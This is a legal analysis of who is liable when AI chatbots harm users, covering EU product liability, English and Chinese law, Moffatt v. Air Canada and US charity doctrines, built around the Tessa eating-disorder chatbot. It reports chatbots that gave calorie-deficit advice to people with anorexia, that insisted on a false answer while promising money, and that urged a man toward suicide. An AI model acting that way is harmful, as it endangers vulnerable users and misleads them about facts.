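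## Strict liability for AI software in the European Union, and the contrast with England and China

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) already counts software as a product, as the AI LEAD Act would in the United States. It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods but left it unclear whether software was covered. Each member state must write the new rules into its own law and may not make them stricter or looser except where the directive allows.

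Suppose that in 2027 a European charity licenses a chatbot like the upgraded Tessa, and a visitor with anorexia relapses after following its calorie advice.

### Whether a wrong answer can be a defective product

The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its binding articles, state clearly that AI systems are software. Under recital 13, it does not matter whether a customer installs the software, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A vendor in Cass's position could not defend itself by saying it had only hosted the tool.

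The same recital contains the vendor's best defense. It excludes information from the definition of a product, so strict liability does not reach the content of digital files such as e-books. This matches the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). In 2016 an Austrian newspaper printed a herbalist's column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave the poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Defectiveness depends on a product's inherent characteristics, and the advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, which was only the medium for a service. The publisher, the printer and the author were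 therefore not strictly liable, although the reader could still try a claim based on fault.

A vendor can argue that a chatbot's answer is no different from printed advice, since a newspaper could have printed every sentence that Tessa sent to Sharon Maxwell. On this view, the software worked as it should by taking in a question and displaying text, and the text caused the harm. AI companies might well make this argument, according to Bertuzzi's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (2024). It resembles the distinction between a book and its ideas that American courts have drawn since *Winter*.

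The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that drafts proposals for European legislation, reads the law differently. Its *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) distinguishes information that a system merely displays from information that it generates. If a platform shows a user somebody's old post about a horseradish remedy with the wrong treatment time, *KRONE* protects the platform. If an AI system composes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the software has caused the injury and its manufacturer can be liable. The institute reaches the same result for a system that picks the one wrong recipe from many correct ones because its training led it to prefer long treatments.

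The institute has the better argument. *KRONE* turned on a product's inherent characteristics, and the way a chatbot composes answers is one of them. Recital 13's examples, media files and e-books, are finished before anyone opens them, unlike a chatbot's answers. The vendor's reading would also mean that strict liability rarely applied to chatbots, since producing text is nearly all they do. The institute is not neutral, however, because by its own account its earlier drafts shaped the directive. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

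If the court agrees with the institute, the two versions of Tessa would probably fall under different rules, because the researchers' prewritten replies look like displayed information, unlike the generated ones. Even the scripted version might face a claim. When it congratulated a user who had typed "Don't eat," the sentence itself was harmless, and the fault lay in the software's choice of it as a reply to that message.

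The vendor can also argue that it provides a service, which would put it outside the directive. The directive covers software that customers use as a service but not services as such, and it does not define the boundary. The institute tentatively proposes asking who is really using the software, based on who chose it over the alternatives, who decides when to run it, who types the input and who first judges the output. With a chatbot on a charity's website, the visitor does all of these things except perhaps choose the tool, so the chatbot is a product. With a cancer-detection system, the hospital does them. The system is still a product in a claim against its vendor, but the hospital's reading of the result is a service.

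### Injuries and defects

Under the directive, people but not organizations can claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health, which recital 21 describes as certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. A relapse into anorexia would qualify, but distress that falls short of a diagnosis would not. The European Law Institute suggests that the new wording may be narrower than some national laws. Financial loss by itself does not count, so a person who missed a payment because of a public body's benefits chatbot would need a different kind of claim.

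A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive also requires courts to consider the specific needs of the group for whom the maker intended the product, whereas in the United States the NEDA visitor would have to argue for that focus. Courts must also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, has failed in that purpose. A chatbot for preventing eating disorders fails at least as badly as a silent smoke alarm if it recommends a calorie deficit.

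Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so disclaimers like the ones Michiel Rauws described would help the vendor very little. The vendor also could not defend itself by arguing that nobody chose the harmful sentence, because under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm.

It is much less clear how much error the public must accept. The European Law Institute stresses that the standard is not absolute safety and that software always has some faults. It also reports a dispute over whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, as American courts do, and expects the dispute to last until the Court of Justice rules. National judges will therefore decide whether one bad reply in a thousand makes a chatbot defective, and they may disagree. A rule that an eating-disorder charity's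 chatbot should never set calorie targets seems easy to defend, but the same rule would be much harder to defend for a general-purpose chatbot. Adding a filter later does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so vendors have no reason to delay repairs for fear of admitting a defect.

### Proof and defenses

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but gets more help than an American plaintiff. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the defendant may have to compile documents to do so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, calls this a significant change for countries whose courts have ordered little disclosure, and notes that in many of them a company cannot withhold its in-house lawyers' messages. For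 a chatbot, the obvious evidence to request is test results, transcripts and upgrade history.

Judges must also presume certain facts unless the defendant rebuts them:

- They presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- They presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
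- They presume a defect, causation or both if complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing fact is likely.

The visitor would probably rely on the presumptions about causation. A transcript would show the advice, but the illness came before it. Courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are hardly any about chatbots. The rule on excessive difficulty may help more, because recital 48 gives a link between a food product and the onset of a health condition as an example of complexity. Christiane Wendehorst, who co-wrote the European Law Institute's paper, told Bertuzzi that this rule is a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, found that the Swedish and Finnish drafts leave out the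 word "excessive," which would make the rule easier to use there.

Causation is harder to establish when the software only prompts a person to act. The European Law Institute expects this to be a hurdle and leaves it to national law. Bertuzzi describes a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot persuaded him to sacrifice himself to reduce his carbon footprint. A court in such a case would have to decide how far the man's own decision broke the causal link between the chatbot's messages and his death. The directive lets courts reduce an award for the injured person's own fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm.

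The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of a short list of defenses. The most familiar is that the defect arose only after the product went on the market. This defense fails if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates, so a vendor could not use it for an upgrade that it installed itself. Another defense is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so a vendor that never tested its tool cannot rely on its own ignorance. This defense looks weak for harmful diet advice anyway, because an afternoon of questions from someone like Maxwell would have exposed the problem. Finland will not allow this defense, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

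### From the model developer to the charity

Strict liability can reach several organizations at once, and the injured person may sue any of them.

| Party | When it is strictly liable | Its main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The tool is defective, even if the fault lies in a component it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Model developer | The model is defective and made the tool defective | The defect came from the integrator's design or instructions |
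| Importer, or the maker's authorized representative | The maker is outside the EU | The defect arose later, outside the maker's control |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the tool outside the maker's control | The modified tool is defective | The damage came from a part it did not change |
| Distributor | Nobody above can be identified in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | Naming a supplier in time |

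For the upgraded Tessa, the model's developer would probably avoid liability by attributing the defect to the integrator's design, much as it would under the American component rule. Bertuzzi notes that a developer still sending updates would find it harder to blame later changes, because the model remains under its control. A developer that gives its model away as free and open-source software, outside any commercial activity, is not liable. The integrator that builds the model into a commercial tool is then solely liable for the model's defects.

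The charity is usually at the bottom of the table, but it can move up by branding or commissioning a tool. A person who puts their name or trademark on a product, and so presents themselves as its maker, counts as a manufacturer. The reason, given in Recital 36, is that this creates the impression that they are involved in production or assume responsibility. A chatbot that carries the charity's name and logo, with no mention of the vendor, comes close to meeting this test. A chatbot with its own name, on a charity's web page that identifies the company behind it, is much further from meeting it. Tessa, which had its own name but appeared on NEDA's website, was somewhere in between. A charity that commissions a tool also counts as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product designed.

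A charity can also become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying the tool. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the risk or creates a new hazard. Correcting the opening hours in a chatbot's answers would not qualify. Turning a general wellness chatbot into one for people with anorexia might, and so might switching off its filter for diet advice. If the vendor offered these settings and allowed the charity to use them, the change was within the manufacturer's control and the vendor remains liable for it. Charities therefore have good reason to get written permission before they customize anything.

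A charity can also become an importer without realizing it, because the directive defines an importer as anyone who places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If a European charity licenses a chatbot directly from an American company and is the first to offer it to the public in Europe, an injured visitor could argue that the charity is the importer. The charity could reply that the vendor had already placed the chatbot on the market by supplying it to the charity. The directive doesn't settle this question.

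The directive covers only products supplied in the course of commercial activity, which can include free products. Recital 26 includes free products in a sponsoring campaign and products for publicly funded services, because both have an economic or business character. Cass's free supply to NEDA would probably count, and so would a publicly funded clinic's tool. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice applied the old directive to a fluid that one municipal hospital had made and another had used on a patient. A hospital that merely uses another company's product in treatment is not strictly liable under these rules, as the court held in 2011 in a case about a heated mattress.

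A charity that is funded by donations and offers its chatbot for free has a better case for avoiding liability than one that delivers services under a government contract, which looks more like the publicly funded provider in recital 26. Recital 14 presumes that non-profits supplying free and open-source software are not acting commercially, but nothing in the directive extends this presumption to the licensed tools that most charities use. Even if the charity is not liable, its vendor remains liable, and the directive bars contract terms that would limit what the injured person can claim.

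### When the EU rules take effect

According to Reed Smith, the new directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, corrected from December 9 in the published text. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive. The date may matter less for AI tools, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. An upgrade like the one that gave Tessa generative answers would bring an old chatbot under the new rules on the day the vendor installed it, but a small update would not.

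Most member states have been slow to transpose the directive. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the fall. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. A person generally can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline the visitor may have to start with the old national law. Denmark plans to keep a rule that makes a distributor prove it was not at fault once the injured person has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them. Charities that pass on other companies' tools there would therefore face a greater risk of liability than the table suggests.

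The EU has given up for now on common rules outside strict liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove claims based on fault. The Commission formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, after concluding that the Parliament and the member states' governments would not agree, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). A visitor who wants to sue the charity for carelessness must therefore rely on national law, as must anyone whose loss is purely financial.

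Breaking a mandatory safety rule in the EU's AI Act can trigger the presumption of a defect, although the act itself does not compensate people. For high-risk systems, the act requires providers (the companies that develop them) to manage risks, test the system and keep technical documentation. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and report serious incidents. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A chatbot for preventing an illness might belong in that group as a medical device, while a simple advice chatbot may not be high-risk. Injured people will therefore have few AI-specific safety duties to rely on for the first year or more of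 the new liability rules.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties that include giving information to the companies that build on those models. Bertuzzi suggests that a developer that hides a relevant limitation of its model might face the presumption too. He expects defects to be much easier to prove in finished applications, where the act's requirements are stricter.

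### England

The new directive does not bind England, although Faegre Drinker expects Northern Ireland to implement it. England's strict liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers "goods." The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers software on its own unlikely to qualify, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), a summary by a member of the expert group for the taskforce's statement. So the act would cover a faulty robot but probably not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the act, including its treatment of software.

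Not every English lawyer accepts this. An article on ChatGPT Health from Outer Temple Chambers, a group of barristers, calls the line between tangible and intangible products "increasingly anachronistic." It relies on *The Software Incubator*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated downloaded software as goods. That case concerned commercial agents and a perpetual license, so it is a poor match for a chatbot that a charity uses over the internet. English courts seem more likely to adopt the Taskforce's view.

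The visitor would therefore have to prove negligence without the EU's presumptions. Whittaker reports that, under the statement, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others tested insufficiently. In Tessa's case, this would leave Cass most exposed to liability and the model's developer largely protected. Slaughter and May adds that a court should look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing or deployment, rather than in the output itself. An English claimant therefore needs to know how the vendor tested the tool, while an EU claimant may not need to. General-purpose developers still face some risk of liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports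 the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

The statement also describes two situations in which the organization offering the tool would be responsible. It may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it held the chatbot out as speaking on its behalf, and a business's website probably implies that it does. An organization may also owe a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot discharge by giving the work to somebody else. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's *New tech old law part 2* (2026) gives the statement's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer. Such duties are rare, and nothing suggests that a charity's website would create one.

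According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the statement adds that a claimant who cannot meet the usual test of factual causation may sometimes succeed by showing that the carelessness materially contributed to the damage. Courts already apply that doctrine in clinical negligence and industrial disease cases. It could help in a Tessa case if the vendor's untested upgrade and the charity's failure to follow up complaints together caused a relapse that neither would have caused alone. The visitor's award could also be reduced if she followed advice she knew to be dangerous, although an illness that makes such advice hard to resist would be a strong counterargument. The statement does not bind any court, and its view that existing law can cope has not yet been tested in a real injury case.

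### China

A Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's wrong answer, and it rejected strict liability. In 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) confirms the main holding and reports that the court published the case on December 29, 2025.

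The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and nothing showed that the company had used the chatbot to make one. It then classified generative AI as a service rather than a product, because its output has no stable, inspectable quality standard. It added that strict liability would overburden providers and hold back innovation. The company could therefore be liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault, because the company had displayed prominent notices that answers might be wrong, used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and completed the required government filings. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

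The reasoning about inspection is open to question, because a vendor can sample a chatbot's answers and count the bad ones even if no single answer is predictable, as the researchers' transcript reviews of Tessa showed. The EU directive also treats AI output as unpredictable, but it places that risk on the manufacturer. The company also won partly because its notices told users about errors. In the EU, such notices would not make a defective product safe.

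The ruling is a weak guide to cases of physical harm, because the man had suffered no actual loss and an error about a campus is far less dangerous than harmful diet advice. The court said that services in healthcare, psychological counseling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and special duties to protect users. A Chinese user harmed by a chatbot like Tessa would have to prove fault, but the vendor could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the usual practice for general-purpose chatbots.

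## When the deploying organization answers for what its tool says

The Hangzhou court refused to hold a company to its chatbot's promise. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal had already held an airline responsible when its chatbot misdescribed the refund policy. The airline was the deployer, since the customer had found the chatbot on its website. The decision does not mention who built the chatbot.

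Someone hurt by Tessa's advice could similarly argue that Tessa's words were NEDA's own. They could also argue that NEDA was careless in choosing, configuring, announcing, monitoring or withdrawing the tool. A sensible lawyer would plead both, because even when a chatbot's words count as the organization's own, the organization is usually liable only if someone was careless.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

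Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

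In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. The claimant must prove five things, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers found all of them:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Rivers based this on the relationship between a service provider and its customer.
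2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot.
3. The defendant made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not explained why its webpage was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate.
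5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." Those words are his paraphrase, though news reports have often attributed them to the airline. He called the argument "remarkable" and held that the chatbot is part of the company's website. The argument would have been just as odd for a human employee, since companies routinely answer for what their staff tell customers.

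Rivers awarded the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, which he put at 650.88 Canadian dollars. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The itemized fares in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two ten-dollar slips in the addition both went against Moffatt.)

The decision has little authority. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and the airline defended itself weakly. The airline relied on its contract terms without filing a copy, so Rivers never decided whether suitable terms could have protected it. His finding of carelessness is also thinly supported, because he did not ask how Air Canada had tested the chatbot and the airline offered no evidence about it. A deployer with good test records could argue that even a careful organization will sometimes publish a wrong answer.

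### Treating the tool's words as the organization's own

American law can reach the same result from older sources. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot be an agent with responsibilities of its own. A New York City judge took much the same view in *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison* (1977), after the electricity company cut off power to an unoccupied house and the pipes froze. The judge held that the company's computer did not relieve it of its duty to take care.

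In England, whether an organization is responsible for what its chatbot says depends on how it presents the chatbot. Enyo Law, a London law firm, notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf. The Taskforce's view is that a business probably vouches for the chatbot on its website. Slaughter and May describe an important exception, which is that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

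NEDA would struggle to use that exception. According to Michigan Public, it was promoting Tessa as "a meaningful prevention resource," and Liz Thompson described the tool as "a moderated, fully automated resource" in a March 2023 email to volunteers. An organization that recommends a tool in those terms does more than relay a machine's output. A disclaimer that the answers might contain errors would not change this much, but a plain statement that nobody at NEDA had reviewed them might.

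Moffatt's loss was financial, but the NEDA visitor fell ill. For physical harm, section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes a person who negligently gives false information liable when someone reasonably acts on it and is hurt. In *Garcia v. Superior Court*, which is unrelated to the Character.AI case, the California Supreme Court applied the section to claims that a parole officer's reassurances about a woman's safety had made her less careful. The visitor's claim would be weakest on whether the advice was false. A calorie deficit makes most people lose weight, so NEDA could say that Tessa's advice was accurate. The visitor would have to reply that it was false as advice on living with an eating disorder, which was what Maxwell had asked about.

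Attribution also does not settle whose carelessness counts. The careless party may have been Cass, which installed the upgrade, and American law does not normally make an organization liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. Section 429 of the same Restatement makes an exception when people accept a contractor's services in the reasonable belief that the organization is providing them. The organization is then liable for physical harm from the contractor's negligence as though it had provided the services itself. Patients have used this rule against hospitals whose emergency doctors turned out to be contractors.

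This rule is probably a bigger threat to NEDA than *Moffatt* is, because not knowing about the upgrade would be no defense. But the American Law Institute wrote the section with human services in mind, so a court would have to extend it to a contractor's software. NEDA's position would also be better if the page had clearly told visitors that another company was running Tessa.

English law reaches a similar result only where the organization owes a non-delegable duty, and a charity's website is unlikely to create one. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that an organization with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

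### California's AB 316

A California statute now rules out Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). The rule covers developers, integrators and deployers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, cites *Moffatt* as an attempt at this defense and acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with it. The bill aimed to rule out this defense early and encourage organizations to vet AI tools before using them. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly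 preserves evidence on those three subjects.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The bill is simple, but its power is doubtful because claimants must still prove every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make a claim any easier to prove.

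If the Tessa case arose in California today, NEDA could not argue in its defense that Tessa had gone off script on its own. It could still argue that Cass had altered the tool without telling NEDA, and that NEDA could not have foreseen the result. NEDA could therefore reuse much of the forbidden defense as an argument about foreseeability. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the category of harm, not the precise event, and bad diet advice is an obvious category of harm for an eating-disorder chatbot.

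In its bulletin *AB 316* (2025), the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore tells its clients, who include public agencies and nonprofits, that liability may fall on the user of the AI rather than on the technology. The statute does not exempt charities.

### Why free help still creates a duty

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect others from a danger they did not create, but if they start to help, they must do so with reasonable care. NEDA could point out that its visitors paid nothing and that it had no obligation to offer them a chatbot. But because it did offer one, it may have owed them reasonable care in running it.

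Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers help given directly to the person at risk. Anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide services they should recognize as necessary to protect another person is liable for physical harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, if that lack of care increased the risk or the other person relied on the help. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, the Kansas court adopted the same wording and explained that payment is not required. It also limited duties to the public, refusing to make a shop warn customers about severe weather they might meet on the way home and shelter them from it.

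Section 324A covers help given to one party for the protection of another. Cass supplied Tessa to NEDA to protect NEDA's visitors, so the visitor could use this section against Cass even though Cass charged nothing. The visitor would have to show that Cass's carelessness increased the risk, that Cass had taken over a duty NEDA owed to the visitor, or that someone's reliance on the service caused the harm.

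NEDA's best authority on risk is the California Supreme Court's *Paz v. State of California* (2000). A developer had agreed to install traffic lights at a Los Angeles junction with poor visibility, as a condition of building homes nearby. The state halted the work over a missing permit with two days of work left. Francisco Paz crashed his motorcycle there in January 1991, five days before the permit arrived. The court held that the developer and its engineers owed him no duty because they had left the junction no more dangerous than before, the city had no duty to install lights, and nobody had relied on the lights being ready by then.

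NEDA could make the same argument about a useless chatbot, because a visitor with anorexia who gets a bland reply is no worse off than before she asked. The court in *Paz* distinguished leaving an existing danger in place from adding a new one. It cited an older case about a highway contractor, who was not responsible for an existing dip in the road but could be liable for loose, wet gravel that his own work had left on it. Tessa's calorie targets are closer to the gravel, because they added a danger for visitors with anorexia.

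A visitor who used Tessa instead of calling the helpline or seeing a doctor could also argue reliance, saying that its existence had kept her from better help. She would need evidence that she would otherwise have sought that help.

Promising to do something creates less of a duty than doing it. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court found no voluntary undertaking by parents who had said they would not allow alcohol at their son's party but did nothing to enforce this. By the same reasoning, Thompson's description of Tessa as "moderated" would not by itself have obliged NEDA to moderate it. But NEDA put Tessa online and invited people to use it, so it had undertaken at least to offer the chatbot with reasonable care.

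These sections cover physical harm only. Under section 552 of the Restatement, a person who gives information can be liable for purely financial loss only if they gave it in the course of a business or profession, or had a financial interest in the transaction. A charity whose free chatbot gives wrong advice about debts or benefits might escape liability on that ground, while an airline would not.

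### The complaints that reached NEDA before May 2023

Herbosch argues that using AI does not raise the standard of care, and that a deployer must choose a suitable tool and supervise it diligently. Where the deployer cannot check individual answers, the law should examine its decision to adopt and keep using the tool.

NEDA's original choice, a scripted program that had done well in a trial, was sound. Its contract with Cass is harder to assess. If Michiel Rauws is right that the contract allowed the upgrade, that clause would help Cass in a contract dispute. It would also hurt NEDA in a negligence claim, because the visitor could ask why NEDA had agreed to let a vendor change a mental health tool without requiring notice and new tests.

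NEDA was responsible for deciding whom the chatbot served. It offered a prevention program on a website that attracts people who are already ill. Asking users at the start whether they had been diagnosed with an eating disorder, and giving a referral to anyone who said yes, would have reduced the mismatch between the program and its users. When Maxwell opened by asking how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, the chatbot listed ideas that included "healthy eating habits."

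NEDA made matters worse by publicizing Tessa while closing its helpline, which encouraged people who might have wanted a human to use a tool designed for milder cases. Thompson later explained that two separate decisions had become "conflated." This suggests that NEDA did not intend that effect, but negligence does not depend on intent.

The visitor's strongest evidence would be the October 2022 complaint. NEDA forwarded Monika Ostroff's screenshots but seems not to have asked how the advice about snacks got into a closed script. If the advice was prewritten, as Rauws says, but not by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft's team, as she says, somebody else had added content to a program that NEDA believed was fixed. Emailing Fitzsimmons-Craft the screenshots might have revealed this seven months before Maxwell's conversation.

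A jury could still side with NEDA. The October message was about snacks, not calorie deficits, and NEDA had some reason to think the problem was over after it reported the fault and the vendor fixed it. Herbosch's point about categories of harm weakens that defense, because both messages gave diet advice to people at risk from dieting.

NEDA's position is much worse if it also reported a generated answer to Cass in early 2023, as Rauws says. He gave no details, citing the user's privacy, but in a lawsuit the visitor could demand the message. Thompson knew of no such report, but that might not matter, because the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the organization. A second off-script answer within months would have been a reason to suspend Tessa until someone checked the whole tool. But if NEDA's staff saw only an odd sentence and asked Cass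 to fix it, NEDA might still not have known that Tessa was composing answers.

After the public complaint, NEDA withdrew Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. Few visitors could prove that they were harmed in that interval, so a claim that NEDA acted too late would have to rest on the earlier warnings. Ostroff also asked what would happen to people who had relied on the helpline. NEDA pointed to its screening tool, its resource map and programs in development. A volunteer may normally stop helping if that leaves nobody worse off than if the help had never started.

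### How much a small charity must check

NEDA could fairly object that it had no means of inspecting Cass's software. Most charities have no engineers, and a vendor that charges nothing has little reason to answer a long technical questionnaire. If courts demanded an audit of the model, small organizations would give up tools that do some good, as the scripted version of Tessa did in its trial. Herbosch accepts part of this argument, since he recognizes that a deployer without expertise has limited ability to verify a tool's output. He would also slightly relax the standard for people who supervise routine tasks, because human attention lapses.

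The charity chose the tool and the audience, and Maxwell showed that finding dangerous answers takes knowledge of the subject, not of the model. Asking twenty test questions a month would take perhaps an hour, a small burden compared with the illustrative $10,000 in treatment costs from Tessa's off-message replies.

An organization that knows nothing about the subject, such as a food bank that licenses a nutrition chatbot, cannot tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. This excuses it for missing subtle errors, but makes its decision to offer health advice harder to defend. It could ask a dietitian to read a sample of answers, or limit the chatbot to questions about opening hours and directions.

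The objection is strongest when the vendor changes the tool without notice. A charity that tested a tool in February has no particular reason to retest it on the day the vendor changes it. Regular checks reduce this risk but don't remove it, so a visitor who used the tool between the change and the next reasonable check would have a weak claim against the charity and a much better one against the vendor.

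### Charitable immunity and damage caps in the United States

A charity may owe a duty, breach it and still pay little. Charitable immunity took hold in the United States after 1876, when the highest court in Massachusetts protected Massachusetts General Hospital by following an English precedent that the House of Lords had already undermined. Most states have since abolished the immunity or cut it back. New York's highest court abandoned it for hospitals in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957). Others keep a version of it, and in 2025 the rules in four of them were as follows:

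| State | Limit on the charity's liability | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | $20,000, or $100,000 for malpractice by a nonprofit healthcare provider | Activities that are primarily commercial |
| New Jersey | No liability to beneficiaries for ordinary negligence; nonprofit hospitals pay up to $250,000 | Gross negligence; claimants who are not beneficiaries |
| Texas | $500,000 per person and $1 million per incident for bodily injury, for charities other than hospitals | Charities without enough insurance; willful negligence or conscious indifference |
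| Virginia | No liability to beneficiaries for employees' ordinary negligence | Careless selection or retention of staff; gross negligence |

Suppose the relapse cost $40,000 to treat. If a Massachusetts charity had offered Tessa, the visitor could have recovered at most $20,000 from the charity, plus interest and costs, with nothing for suffering. A New Jersey charity would probably have paid nothing, because someone who seeks help from a charity's chatbot looks like a beneficiary, and a charity that forwards complaints to its vendor is unlikely to be grossly negligent. The Texas cap would not have reduced the recovery.

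Virginia's rule is the hardest to apply. Its immunity developed for employees' mistakes, so a visitor could argue that it does not cover a chatbot's. She could also argue that choosing a tool carelessly is like choosing staff carelessly, which the immunity has never covered. The second argument fits the facts better, because a deployer's own judgment matters most when it selects the tool.

A website has visitors from every state, which makes it unclear which state's rule applies. In *Schultz v. Boy Scouts of America* (1985), New York's highest court applied New Jersey's charitable immunity rule to a New Jersey family's claim, even though some of the abuse had taken place in New York. The home states of the visitor and the charity can therefore matter as much as the state where the visitor sues.

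None of these limits protects the vendor, Cass, and the rules for dividing damages would determine whether it had to pay the charity's share as well as its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objects to immunity in general because it leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause and gives organizations less reason to plan carefully. Supporters of immunity answer that donors give money to fund a charity's work, not to pay damages, though insurance has weakened that argument.

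### The Volunteer Protection Act

Congress passed the Volunteer Protection Act in 1997 to stop the fear of lawsuits from discouraging volunteers. It shields volunteers of nonprofits and government bodies from personal liability for ordinary negligence within their responsibilities. They lose that protection for gross negligence, reckless or criminal misconduct, or conscious, flagrant indifference to the safety of the person harmed. The Act covers unpaid directors but not salaried chief executives.

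The act expressly leaves the organization's own liability unchanged. If a volunteer on NEDA's helpline had carelessly given a caller a calorie target, the caller could have sued NEDA but probably not the volunteer. Replacing volunteers with a chatbot therefore doesn't change the charity's protection. The act could protect an unpaid board member who approved Tessa, or a volunteer assigned to read its transcripts who missed something.

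### Charities and trustees in England

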